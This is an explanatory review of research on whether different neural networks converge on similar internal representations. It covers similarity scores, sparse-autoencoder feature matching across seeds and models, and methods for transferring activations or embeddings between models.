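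The study measured how quickly overlap at k = 10 falls as the collection grows. Each tenfold increase in the number of images multiplied the typical overlap by about 0.27 for image models paired with language models, 0.62 for pairs of vision models, and 0.98 for language models that differed only in their random seed. Chance overlap would be multiplied by 0.1. Counting ten neighbours in a larger collection is a stricter test, so a lower score does not contradict the earlier one. But overlap falls much more between image and language models than between models of the same modality, which supports Koepke and colleagues' main point.

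The criticism of calibration is more serious because the threshold for CKA depends on the layers whose activity spreads over the most dimensions, which need not be the layers where two networks are most similar. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.55 and 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model looks less aligned even though its raw score is higher.

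Something similar happened with real models. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When the researchers chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

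Their own results are also fragile. Two of the four families had only three model sizes. The trends also depended on a small preprocessing step from the original study, which cuts off extreme activations. Without it, even the trend that had held up under every earlier criticism reversed in one family. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation with size changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

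The researchers also tested whether a simple difference in scale could explain why neighbours match better than distances. One network might stretch all distances by a common rule, such as squaring them, which would preserve their order. Allowing for any such rule explained almost none of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, so image and language models do place many inputs differently. The best-supported conclusion is that they share broad groupings well above chance. It is not yet clear whether their overall layouts are becoming more similar.

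### Agreement between language models

Language models might agree more with each other because they all process text. Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 16 language models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded activations at the last token of each problem.

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that models process their inputs similarly but produce answers differently. Chance inflation raises scores, so it can't easily explain the low figure. But the same study reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the gap may depend heavily on how the layers are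 divided.

The models' representations were also more similar on problems that most of the models failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. If models converged by representing reality correctly, we might expect their representations to be more similar on the problems that most of them solved. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems, the models spread their attention more evenly over the text and so process it less distinctively.

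Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang explain this by arguing that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly. Their explanation resembles the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The difference between hard and easy common-sense problems was only 0.007, so the main finding depends on two of the four subjects.

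### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling shows how similar two networks would look if their activations had nothing to do with each other. It does not show how similar they would look if they had learned nothing. For that, Usama and Chang compared networks with random weights:

| Score | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

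The first row alone would be weak evidence, because the networks have thousands of dimensions and there were only 800 problems. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA becomes inflated under these conditions. Training doesn't change a network's width, but it can change how many dimensions the network uses, so it could also change the amount of inflation.

Inflation of this kind cannot explain the second row. With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance overlap is about 0.006. Even if each problem's neighbours were drawn at random from the 200 problems in its subject, overlap would be about 0.025. The overlap between untrained networks must therefore come from something in the text. One likely reason is that an untrained network assigns the same starting vector to every occurrence of a token, so problems with many words in common can have similar activations in any such network.

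Comparing a score with one from shuffled data would not show how much of the agreement comes from shared words, because shuffling destroys that agreement too. A score can therefore be far above the shuffled baseline without reflecting anything the networks learned. This problem should be smaller when comparing images with captions, since there is no obvious reason for untrained networks to group pixels and words the same way.

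Usama and Chang's conclusion that training makes language models diverge is less certain. Trained models had a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers, higher than the overall figure for untrained models, so the overall result for trained models depends on the choice of layers.

### What a single score leaves out

A similarity score for a whole representation does not identify which features two networks share. Suppose each network encodes two unrelated features of equal strength. CKA is 0.5 if the networks share one feature exactly and their remaining features are unrelated. It is also 0.5 if each feature in one network has an imperfect counterpart in the other, with a correlation of 0.71.

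High scores can also hide important differences. Suppose two networks share a strong feature, and each also has a second feature with a tenth of the standard deviation. If these weaker features are unrelated, CKA is still 0.9999. Yet later layers can amplify the weaker feature, so it might determine each network's answer.

These scores also don't measure whether a network uses the information it shares with others. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. To test whether the models used this information, they removed the relevant directions from a model's activations. Only 1.5 percent of its answers changed, and 5.5 percent changed in a test with more problems.

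This is only modest evidence that the models ignored the shared signal, because the signal was already weak and the models may have encoded the same information in other directions too. But no similarity score could have settled whether the models used the signal, because that requires an intervention.

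## Matching individual features across models

A similarity score compares representations as wholes. To find out which features two networks share, researchers have to divide each representation into parts and look for a counterpart to each part in the other network. The answer depends on the choice of parts. Few neurons have counterparts, although they are the obvious parts to choose.

### Matching neurons

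In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the neuron matching of Li and colleagues to five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly rotating the other copy's layers. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the four other copies, was above 0.5.

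Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3 percent) counted as universal, compared with about 4 percent in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons had a clear role, such as activating in medical text or when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. They appeared early, more than 80 percent stayed universal from one stage to the next, and switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

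The copies may still have many features in common despite these low shares. In the earlier example of a rotated network, network B had the same fur feature as network A but spread it over two neurons. To match such features, researchers first have to find their directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of the network under study, which itself stays fixed. Its input is the list of activations h at one layer for one token. It computes

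z = σ(Eh + b)

h′ = Dz + c

Each latent is an entry in the dictionary and a candidate feature. The encoder E has one row of weights for each latent, and multiplying h by that row and adding a bias gives the latent's score. There are usually many more latents than neurons, for example 24,576 latents for a layer with 768 dimensions.

The selection step σ then sets most of the scores to zero. Older designs use ReLU, which zeroes negative scores, and penalize the rest during training. TopK designs keep only the k highest scores, where k is often 64 or 128.

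The decoder D contains one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results, plus a fixed list of numbers c, to produce the reconstruction h′. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce

loss = |h − h′|² + α × penalty(z)

where the penalty is typically the sum of the latents' activations. TopK designs can leave it out, because the selection step already limits how many latents are active. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. The hope is that the best way to rebuild activations from a few parts is to use the parts that the network itself combined.

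Network B, for example, represents fur in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and wheels in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose it also represents snow in the direction opposite to fur, (−0.6, −0.8), and that an autoencoder with no biases has learned these three directions. The photograph of a dog has activations (3, 4), so the scores are 5 for fur, 0 for wheels and −5 for snow. ReLU sets the negative score to 0, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4). The photograph of the dog in a car has activations (−1, 7), so fur and wheels both score 5, and the decoder again rebuilds the input exactly.

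The fur latent matches A's fur neuron exactly on all four photographs from the earlier example, which no single neuron in B does.

### Pairing latents by what they respond to

Researchers cannot directly compare the directions of latents in two models, because each model has its own activation space. Instead, they run the same text through both models and record every latent's activation at every token. They pair each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

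Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, used this method to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the same dataset and divide text into the same tokens. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each layer of both models, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia latent, comparing them over a million tokens.

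They also made two comparisons that should give higher correlations, one with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed and one with a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

| Pythia latents matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random autoencoders | About 0.2 at most |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia from a different seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia model, with new autoencoders | 0.806 |

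Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did. The largest gap, 0.194, is between the last row, where the language model is the same, and a perfect correlation. Much of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba may therefore come from the autoencoders.

Matched latents also lay at similar relative depths. For example, a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to have its match near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Neurons matched much less closely than latents, with an average best correlation of 0.291.

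More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. These latents typically responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix, and because both models receive identical tokens, these matches are unsurprising. Latents with more complex meanings mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents can represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. The two models might instead divide the theme differently, and a correlation cannot distinguish these possibilities. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that only one architecture had.

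### Whether matched latents have the same arrangement

Two models could have matching latents but arrange them differently. Each latent has a decoder direction, which we can treat as a point in the model's activation space. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents by correlation and then asked whether these points form the same pattern in both models.

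The comparison used two scores, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). SVCCA finds directions in the two spaces along which paired latents line up, and averages the correlations along them. It is fairly lenient because it allows each space to be stretched. RSA compares the distances between latents in one model with the distances between their counterparts in the other.

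Lan and colleagues compared matched latents from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. RSA was only 0.195, although random pairing gave almost zero. This gap resembles the results for whole representations, where distances matched much less closely across models than looser kinds of structure did.

These scores describe only the pairs of latents left after filtering, usually about 20 percent. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, which had greatly lowered the scores. They also removed pairs whose latents had none of their five most activating tokens in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. The random baseline shows that the remaining latents are arranged similarly in both models, but not how many of a model's features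 have a counterpart.

Groups of latents for related words gave mixed results. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. In two Gemma models, latents for countries scored 0.39 compared with 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method across all layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to test whether features recur despite the difference in size. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 in the middle layers, compared with 0.005 to 0.034 for random pairings, and was about 0.35 in the early layers. RSA peaked at 0.22. The study is mainly a more thorough test of a model pair that Lan and colleagues had also examined, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Both models come from the same developer, and a fourfold difference in size is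 small compared with the range of current models.

### The same model, a different seed

All these studies assume that a sparse autoencoder finds the features of the model it was trained on. If so, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights.

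Because both autoencoders describe the same activation space, Paulo and Belrose could compare the latents' directions instead of their activity. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost never that close.

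In an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared, compared with 42 percent in one with about 33,000 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M. After seven more autoencoders were trained on the same layer of Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in each autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well where it would be active, but the second autoencoder had no similar latent. A latent with a clear meaning therefore may not appear in another training run.

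Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. Their result is not direct evidence against universality, because each comparison involved only one language model. But it limits what matching can tell us about two models. If a latent has no counterpart in the second model's autoencoder, the second model may lack the feature, or its autoencoder may have missed it.

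TopK autoencoders were more sensitive to the random seed than ReLU autoencoders with an activity penalty. Wang and colleagues used the ReLU design in their main experiment, which may help explain why the autoencoders from their repeated training runs agreed fairly well.

A shared seed can instead make results look too consistent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They suspect this inflated earlier matches between neighbouring layers of one model. Lan and colleagues used the same collection to compare two models whose layers had different widths. The starting weights therefore cannot have been identical, but it is unclear whether the shared seed had any effect.

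### Which latents come back

Counting matches between two autoencoders treats all latents as equally important. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) addressed this by estimating how reliably each latent reappears and how much it matters. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often a latent in one had a close match in the others.

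On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95 percent of the time, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing at most 5 percent of the time. These figures are compatible with the 30 percent for Llama, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and a dictionary an eighth of the size.

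Stable latents carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions when it used that reconstruction. Unstable latents are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for each stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage.

Stable and unstable latents also differed in meaning. Automatically written descriptions used the word "substring" for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4 percent of unstable latents and 32 percent of stable ones. Many stable latents responded to whole words, while unstable ones often responded to fragments, which is compatible with the strong matches for single tokens that Wang and colleagues found.

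Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are mostly different ways of describing the same subspace. Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might place latents at Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, and another might place them at Tuesday, Thursday and Sunday. None of the latents would match closely, but both sets would cover the same plane.

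To see whether this could happen, they built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the leading directions of the subspace spanned by one autoencoder's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of another. This supports the explanation, but the subspaces had an effective dimension of around 60 percent of the layer's total. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the squared length of a typical direction, so the match is more informative for the few strongest directions than for the subspace as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises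 this way.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so stability was a better test of whether the autoencoder had found something the network learned.

### Data, settings and crowded directions

Instability might simply be a sign of too little training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the other end of the range. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a TopK-type autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, they found:

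| Training activations | Same partner for encoder and decoder | Also a cosine above 0.7 for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Even the smallest training set gave reconstructions nearly as good as the reference, so two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations about equally well with largely different latents. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

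The standard in the middle column is weak. In one pair with a cosine of around 0.5, the first latent responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail had the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents. The two autoencoders probably started from the same random weights, so some of this agreement may have existed before training.

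In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict from a single autoencoder which of its latents would reappear under other random seeds. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M at several settings, using three seeds for each. With 64 active latents per token, 64 percent of the latents were stable across all three seeds. The figure was 56 percent with 128 active latents and only 3.4 percent with 256. Most latents in the 256 setting were never or almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16 percent were stable. The percentage of reproducible features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the autoencoder's settings.

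The best single predictor of a latent's stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between the latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding identified the stable one 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for activation frequency. Combining six such measures raised accuracy to 87 percent.

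Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every autoencoder would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom in where to place the latents. The shared-subspace explanation leads to the same expectation if the unstable latents are packed closely together.

Crowded latents might only look stable, because a latent with many close neighbours has more chances to pass the matching threshold with the wrong partner. To test this, Lim and colleagues compared the latents' activity on the same text. With 64 active latents, stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with their matches and at most 0.03 with the second-closest candidates, so the matches seem genuine. Crowded latents may be stable because autoencoders consistently devote many latents to the topics that matter most for reconstruction. But all the autoencoders received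 the data in the same order, which probably made them agree more than fully independent runs would.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models at once instead of training separate autoencoders and matching their latents. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced this for vision models, with an autoencoder that takes the activations of any one model and is trained to reconstruct those of all the others. The paper found shared latents ranging from colours and textures to parts and whole objects.

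In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did something similar for four language models with between one and two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models divide text into different tokens, so the researchers first aligned stretches of tokens that spell out the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same 32,768 numbered latents. In training, they also share the same 128 active latents for each stretch of text. Half the time a vote across the models determines which latents are active, and half the time one randomly chosen model does.

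With latents selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3 percent of the variance in the models' activations. Separate autoencoders explained 83.1 percent, so the shared dictionary achieved 96.6 percent of their explained variance.

That number is less impressive than it sounds, because each model has a separate decoder. Latent 7 could stand for medicine in Qwen and French in Llama, and each decoder could still rebuild its own model's activations. Sharing one choice of latents makes this harder, because both models have to use latent 7 on the same text. The training loss makes it harder still, because each decoder also has to rebuild its model's activations from the latent activations of every other model.

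Ognev and colleagues measured how much this second requirement matters by removing it, in an earlier and smaller version of the experiment:

| | With the cross-model loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance relative to separate autoencoders | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Variance explained from another model's latents | 60.2% | 4.2% |
| Typical correlation of a latent between models | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Top 50 tokens common to all four models | 20 | 10 |

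Reconstruction hardly changed, although the latents became much less alike. A high reconstruction score is therefore almost no evidence that the latents mean the same thing in each model. Without the loss, the overlap in top tokens was still far above the near-zero level expected by chance. But the models shared one choice of latents during training, so this agreement wasn't entirely spontaneous either.

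Ognev and colleagues use three signs that models share features: the models select the same latents, the latents' activations are correlated across models, and a description written for a latent in one model also fits it in the others. They acknowledge that training directly encourages the first two. Training does not directly reward the third, but descriptions are likely to transfer whenever activations are strongly correlated, so it is not an independent test. Only a minority of latents had descriptions clear enough to include in the main comparison.

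The latents' effects on the models' outputs are further removed from the training loss, and these effects agreed less between models. A score for each latent's influence on the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. The same latent can therefore respond to similar text in two models but affect their outputs differently.

The cross-model loss succeeded while barely worsening reconstruction, which would be hard to explain if the models encoded unrelated information. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company, by training only a new encoder and decoder. Hunyuan did about as well as with its own autoencoder. The experiment shows that a common vocabulary can describe these models with little loss in reconstruction quality, but not that separately trained autoencoders would have learned the same vocabulary.

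### What recurs across 162 vision models

None of the studies of language models compared more than a few networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, from May 2026, compared 162 vision models without using sparse autoencoders. For each model, the researchers calculated how similar its late-layer activations were for every pair of photographs in a set of 22,248 photographs of objects, then approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more, and two photographs are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. Photographs of animals might score highly on one dimension, and photographs of red objects on another.

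They matched the dimensions of every pair of models one to one and calculated how well each dimension agreed with its partners in the other 161 models. Corrected for chance, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model typically gave 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were well below the practical maximum. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement is unlikely to have come from the photographs or the method alone.

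The researchers showed people the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. In 80 percent of the most universal dimensions, they identified a shared object or concept, sometimes combined with a similar appearance. Purely visual dimensions, such as those for colour or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality.

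However, universal dimensions were no more important to the models than dimensions specific to one model. Removing a dimension of either kind did about the same damage to the reconstruction of the similarity table. In GPT-2, by contrast, the latents that reappeared carried most of the signal, but they reappeared in new autoencoders for the same model, which is a much weaker requirement than recurring in a different model.

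The study found no design choice that explained universality. A model's average score correlated at 0.08 with its number of parameters and −0.04 with its accuracy on ImageNet. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same task, nor did a larger set of training images among 12 models. Some of these groups were too small to rule out moderate effects.

In one controlled comparison of networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. All of them still scored well below the typical model in the full set.

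The lack of a link with accuracy is hard to reconcile with Huh and colleagues' finding that vision models that solve more tasks have more similar representations. However, Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours, whereas this study averaged over 50 broad dimensions, so more capable models might agree more about fine detail without sharing more of these dimensions.

The features that recur also seem to differ between vision and language models. Across vision models they were mostly conceptual, while the closest matches between Pythia and Mamba were for single tokens. The inputs may explain part of this difference. Language models receive words as ready-made units, so a feature for one word is easy to learn and match, but no pixel or small patch of a photograph corresponds to a dog.

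The choice of method probably contributes too. A sparse autoencoder has room for thousands of narrow latents, while this method summarises everything in 50 dimensions. The photographs also came from 1,854 object categories with 12 examples each, which favours dimensions that group objects by kind. The researchers found a similar ranking of models with a second, less tidy set of object photographs. They note that they have not tested complex scenes or images of little interest to people.

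## Moving representations from one model to another

Two models can have features that respond to the same text even if neither model could use the other's features. To test whether a model can use another's representations, researchers convert activations from one model and insert them into the other. If the second model then behaves as it would with its own activations, its later layers must be able to use the converted ones.

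This test is more demanding than a similarity score, because two representations can have a CKA of 0.9999 and still differ in the one weak feature that determines the answer. But a success is weaker evidence that the representations match when the conversion is more flexible, because a large network trained to convert activations could compute the answer itself. A failure is also ambiguous, since the models may differ or the researchers may have chosen the wrong kind of conversion.

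The approach grew out of model stitching, which joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer. Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015 and Bansal and colleagues in 2021 found that a linear connection is often sufficient, as Dar (2025) recounts in *mini-vec2vec*. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues described each input by its similarity to an agreed set of reference inputs. This description is the same for networks that differ only by a rotation. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* lists stitching among the findings that led to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

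### Replacing Germany with France

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with much simpler conversions. In the main example, a recipient model reads "The capital of Germany is" and would normally answer "Berlin". The researchers take a donor model's activations at the word "France", convert them, and substitute them for the recipient's activations at "Germany" in one layer. The recipient's remaining layers run as usual, and the answer changes to "Paris".

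They chose this position because earlier research suggests that a model's early and middle layers build a description of the subject at its last token, which later layers use to look up the answer. The donor is therefore meant to supply only the subject, and the capital has to come from the recipient's own weights. This matters because Usama and Chang found much less similarity between the models' later layers, and the test does not require those layers to be alike.

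The conversion is

z′ = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where z_A is the donor's activation, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average activations at subject tokens, R is a rotation and s is a single number. In words, we subtract the donor's average, rotate the result, scale it, and add the recipient's average. Suppose the donor's activation for France is (7, 1) and its average is (2, 1). The difference is (5, 0). Rotating it by about 53 degrees gives (3, 4), and doubling that gives (6, 8). If the recipient's average is (1, 1), the activation to insert is (7, 9).

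To find R, Cheng and colleagues ran both models on the same facts, fewer than 5,000 for each pair. They put the activations into two tables, Z_A and Z_B, with one column per fact, and subtracted the averages. The rotation that brings the donor's points closest to the recipient's comes from a direct calculation:

Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The first equation splits a table into a rotation, a stretch Σ and another rotation, and the second leaves out the stretch. The scale s is the overall spread of the recipient's activations divided by the overall spread of the donor's. R is only loosely a rotation, because it may also include a reflection, and when the models have different widths it has to drop dimensions or leave some unused.

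### How often the swap works

The study used 12 base models (models not further trained as assistants) from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 27 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair used only facts that both models could recall. They chose the layers on one set of subjects and measured success on another, so success on a subject such as France could not depend on its earlier use.

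A swap counted as a success if the recipient gave the donor's answer. The median success rate across pairs was 41 percent, with a range of 34 to 46 percent. The controls included random and shuffled rotations, and none exceeded 2.2 percent for any pair.

The recipient's own activation for "France" changed the answer only 55 percent of the time, so the donor's 41 percent is about three quarters of the practical maximum. The maximum is probably low partly because the swap affects only one layer, and the representations of later words in the prompt may already contain information about Germany from earlier layers. For individual pairs, the donor's activation worked about 60 to 93 percent as often as the recipient's own.

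Whether two models belonged to the same family made little difference. The median rate was 43 percent for the nine pairs within a family and 40 percent for the eleven cross-family pairs. The highest rate was for GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different companies. However, Llama-3.1-8B was in ten of the eleven cross-family pairs, so those comparisons are far from independent.

Cheng and colleagues also tried other conversions, including ridge regression, which can stretch the space as well as turn it, and a small trained neural network:

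| Conversion | Pairs where it beat the rotation | No significant difference | Pairs where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Same rotation, least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The table suggests that transfer depends on the size of the converted activations as well as on the rotation between the models' spaces. When two sets of points match imperfectly, methods that minimise the average error shrink their predictions towards the average. If the match after rotation has a correlation of 0.6, the least-squares scale puts the converted activations only 60 percent as far from the average as the recipient's own. The recipient may process such an activation as if it represented a vague, generic subject. Rescaling removed most of ridge regression's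 disadvantage, so its extra freedom to stretch the space probably had little effect either way.

A rotation can also fit data flexibly, because in 4,096 dimensions it has over eight million adjustable parameters. The held-out subjects protect against overfitting, and a much smaller rotation worked fairly well too. With only 256 directions per model, it had about 33,000 adjustable parameters and kept a median of 74 percent of the full rotation's success rate.

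Chaining two rotations, from model A to model B and then from B to model C, worked 99 percent as well, at the median, as converting directly from A to C. If A and B had shared one set of properties and B and C a different set, most of the signal would have been lost, so the result suggests that all three models share whatever the rotations carry.

### What was and was not transferred

The experiment tested only factual recall, and each swap moved only one activation. The recipient's own prompt supplied the relation, such as "capital of", so the donor's activation had to supply little more than the subject. It also only had to be close enough to the recipient's usual activation for the later layers to process it as France. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that models' representations match better on which items are neighbours than on the distances between items.

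The main test used only facts that both models already knew, so its success rate does not measure how much their knowledge overlaps. A further test used "dark memories", facts that Cheng and colleagues believe the recipient stores but fails to recall. The donor's activation recovered 18 percent of them, while controls recovered at most 1.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because the model represents the subject poorly, even though its weights contain the answer. This explanation holds only if the donor's activation conveyed the subject but not the answer.

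The conversion also needed paired examples, in which both models had processed the same subjects. Wasserstein Procrustes, which aligns data without known pairs, did worse than the fitted rotation in 16 of 20 cases. However, researchers have converted a different kind of representation without pairs.

### Translating without paired examples

A text embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole passage. Search engines use embeddings to find texts with similar meanings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. It translates embeddings from one model into those of another, even though the two models have never processed the same text.

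This is possible for the same reason that you can line up two unlabelled maps of the same towns by matching the pattern of dots. It would fail if the pattern were too regular. For example, you could match the five features in the toy model's pentagon in ten equally good ways. The method therefore works only if both models arrange texts in the same irregular pattern.

Vec2vec converts embeddings from both models into a shared space and back out again. During training, other networks try to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Three further requirements keep it from producing realistic embeddings of the wrong texts:

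- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- So should one that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between embeddings.

For one pair of models, removing the last requirement reduced accuracy from 91 percent to about zero.

Jha and colleagues trained most translators on a million passages per model, drawn from questions and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, they checked whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. The results depended on the models' backbones, the pretrained networks on which their developers had built them:

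| Test | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|
| Different backbones | 82–100% |
| Same backbone | 99–100% |
| Different backbones, medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, trained on images and text | 0–72% |
| One pair, with 10,000 embeddings from one model | 1% |

The results for models with the same backbone are weak evidence of convergence, because comparing their embeddings without translation was already 99 to 100 percent accurate. Models built on the same pretrained network may have kept much of its coordinate system. On medical records, translating between two such models, E5 and GTE, reduced accuracy from 98 percent to 60 percent or less.

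When the two models had different backbones, untranslated embeddings did no better than chance, so the 82 to 100 percent accuracy came from the translation. But only three of 15 training runs for one such pair reached 80 percent accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. With 50,000 embeddings instead of 10,000, accuracy in the last row of the table rose to 81 percent.

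Some of these failures came from the training method. Dar replaced it with a nearly pure rotation. The procedure groups each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters, pairs the clusters by how similar they are to one another, fits a rotation to these rough matches, and refines it. This took less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. Dar's method used only 60,000 passages and was 96 to 100 percent accurate for every pair of models in the main experiment.

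Even then, the translated embeddings were not especially close to their targets. After Dar subtracted each model's average embedding, the typical cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.71. The correct text still ranked first because the other 8,191 were further away. As with the France swap, a method can pick out the right item even when the exact layouts differ considerably.

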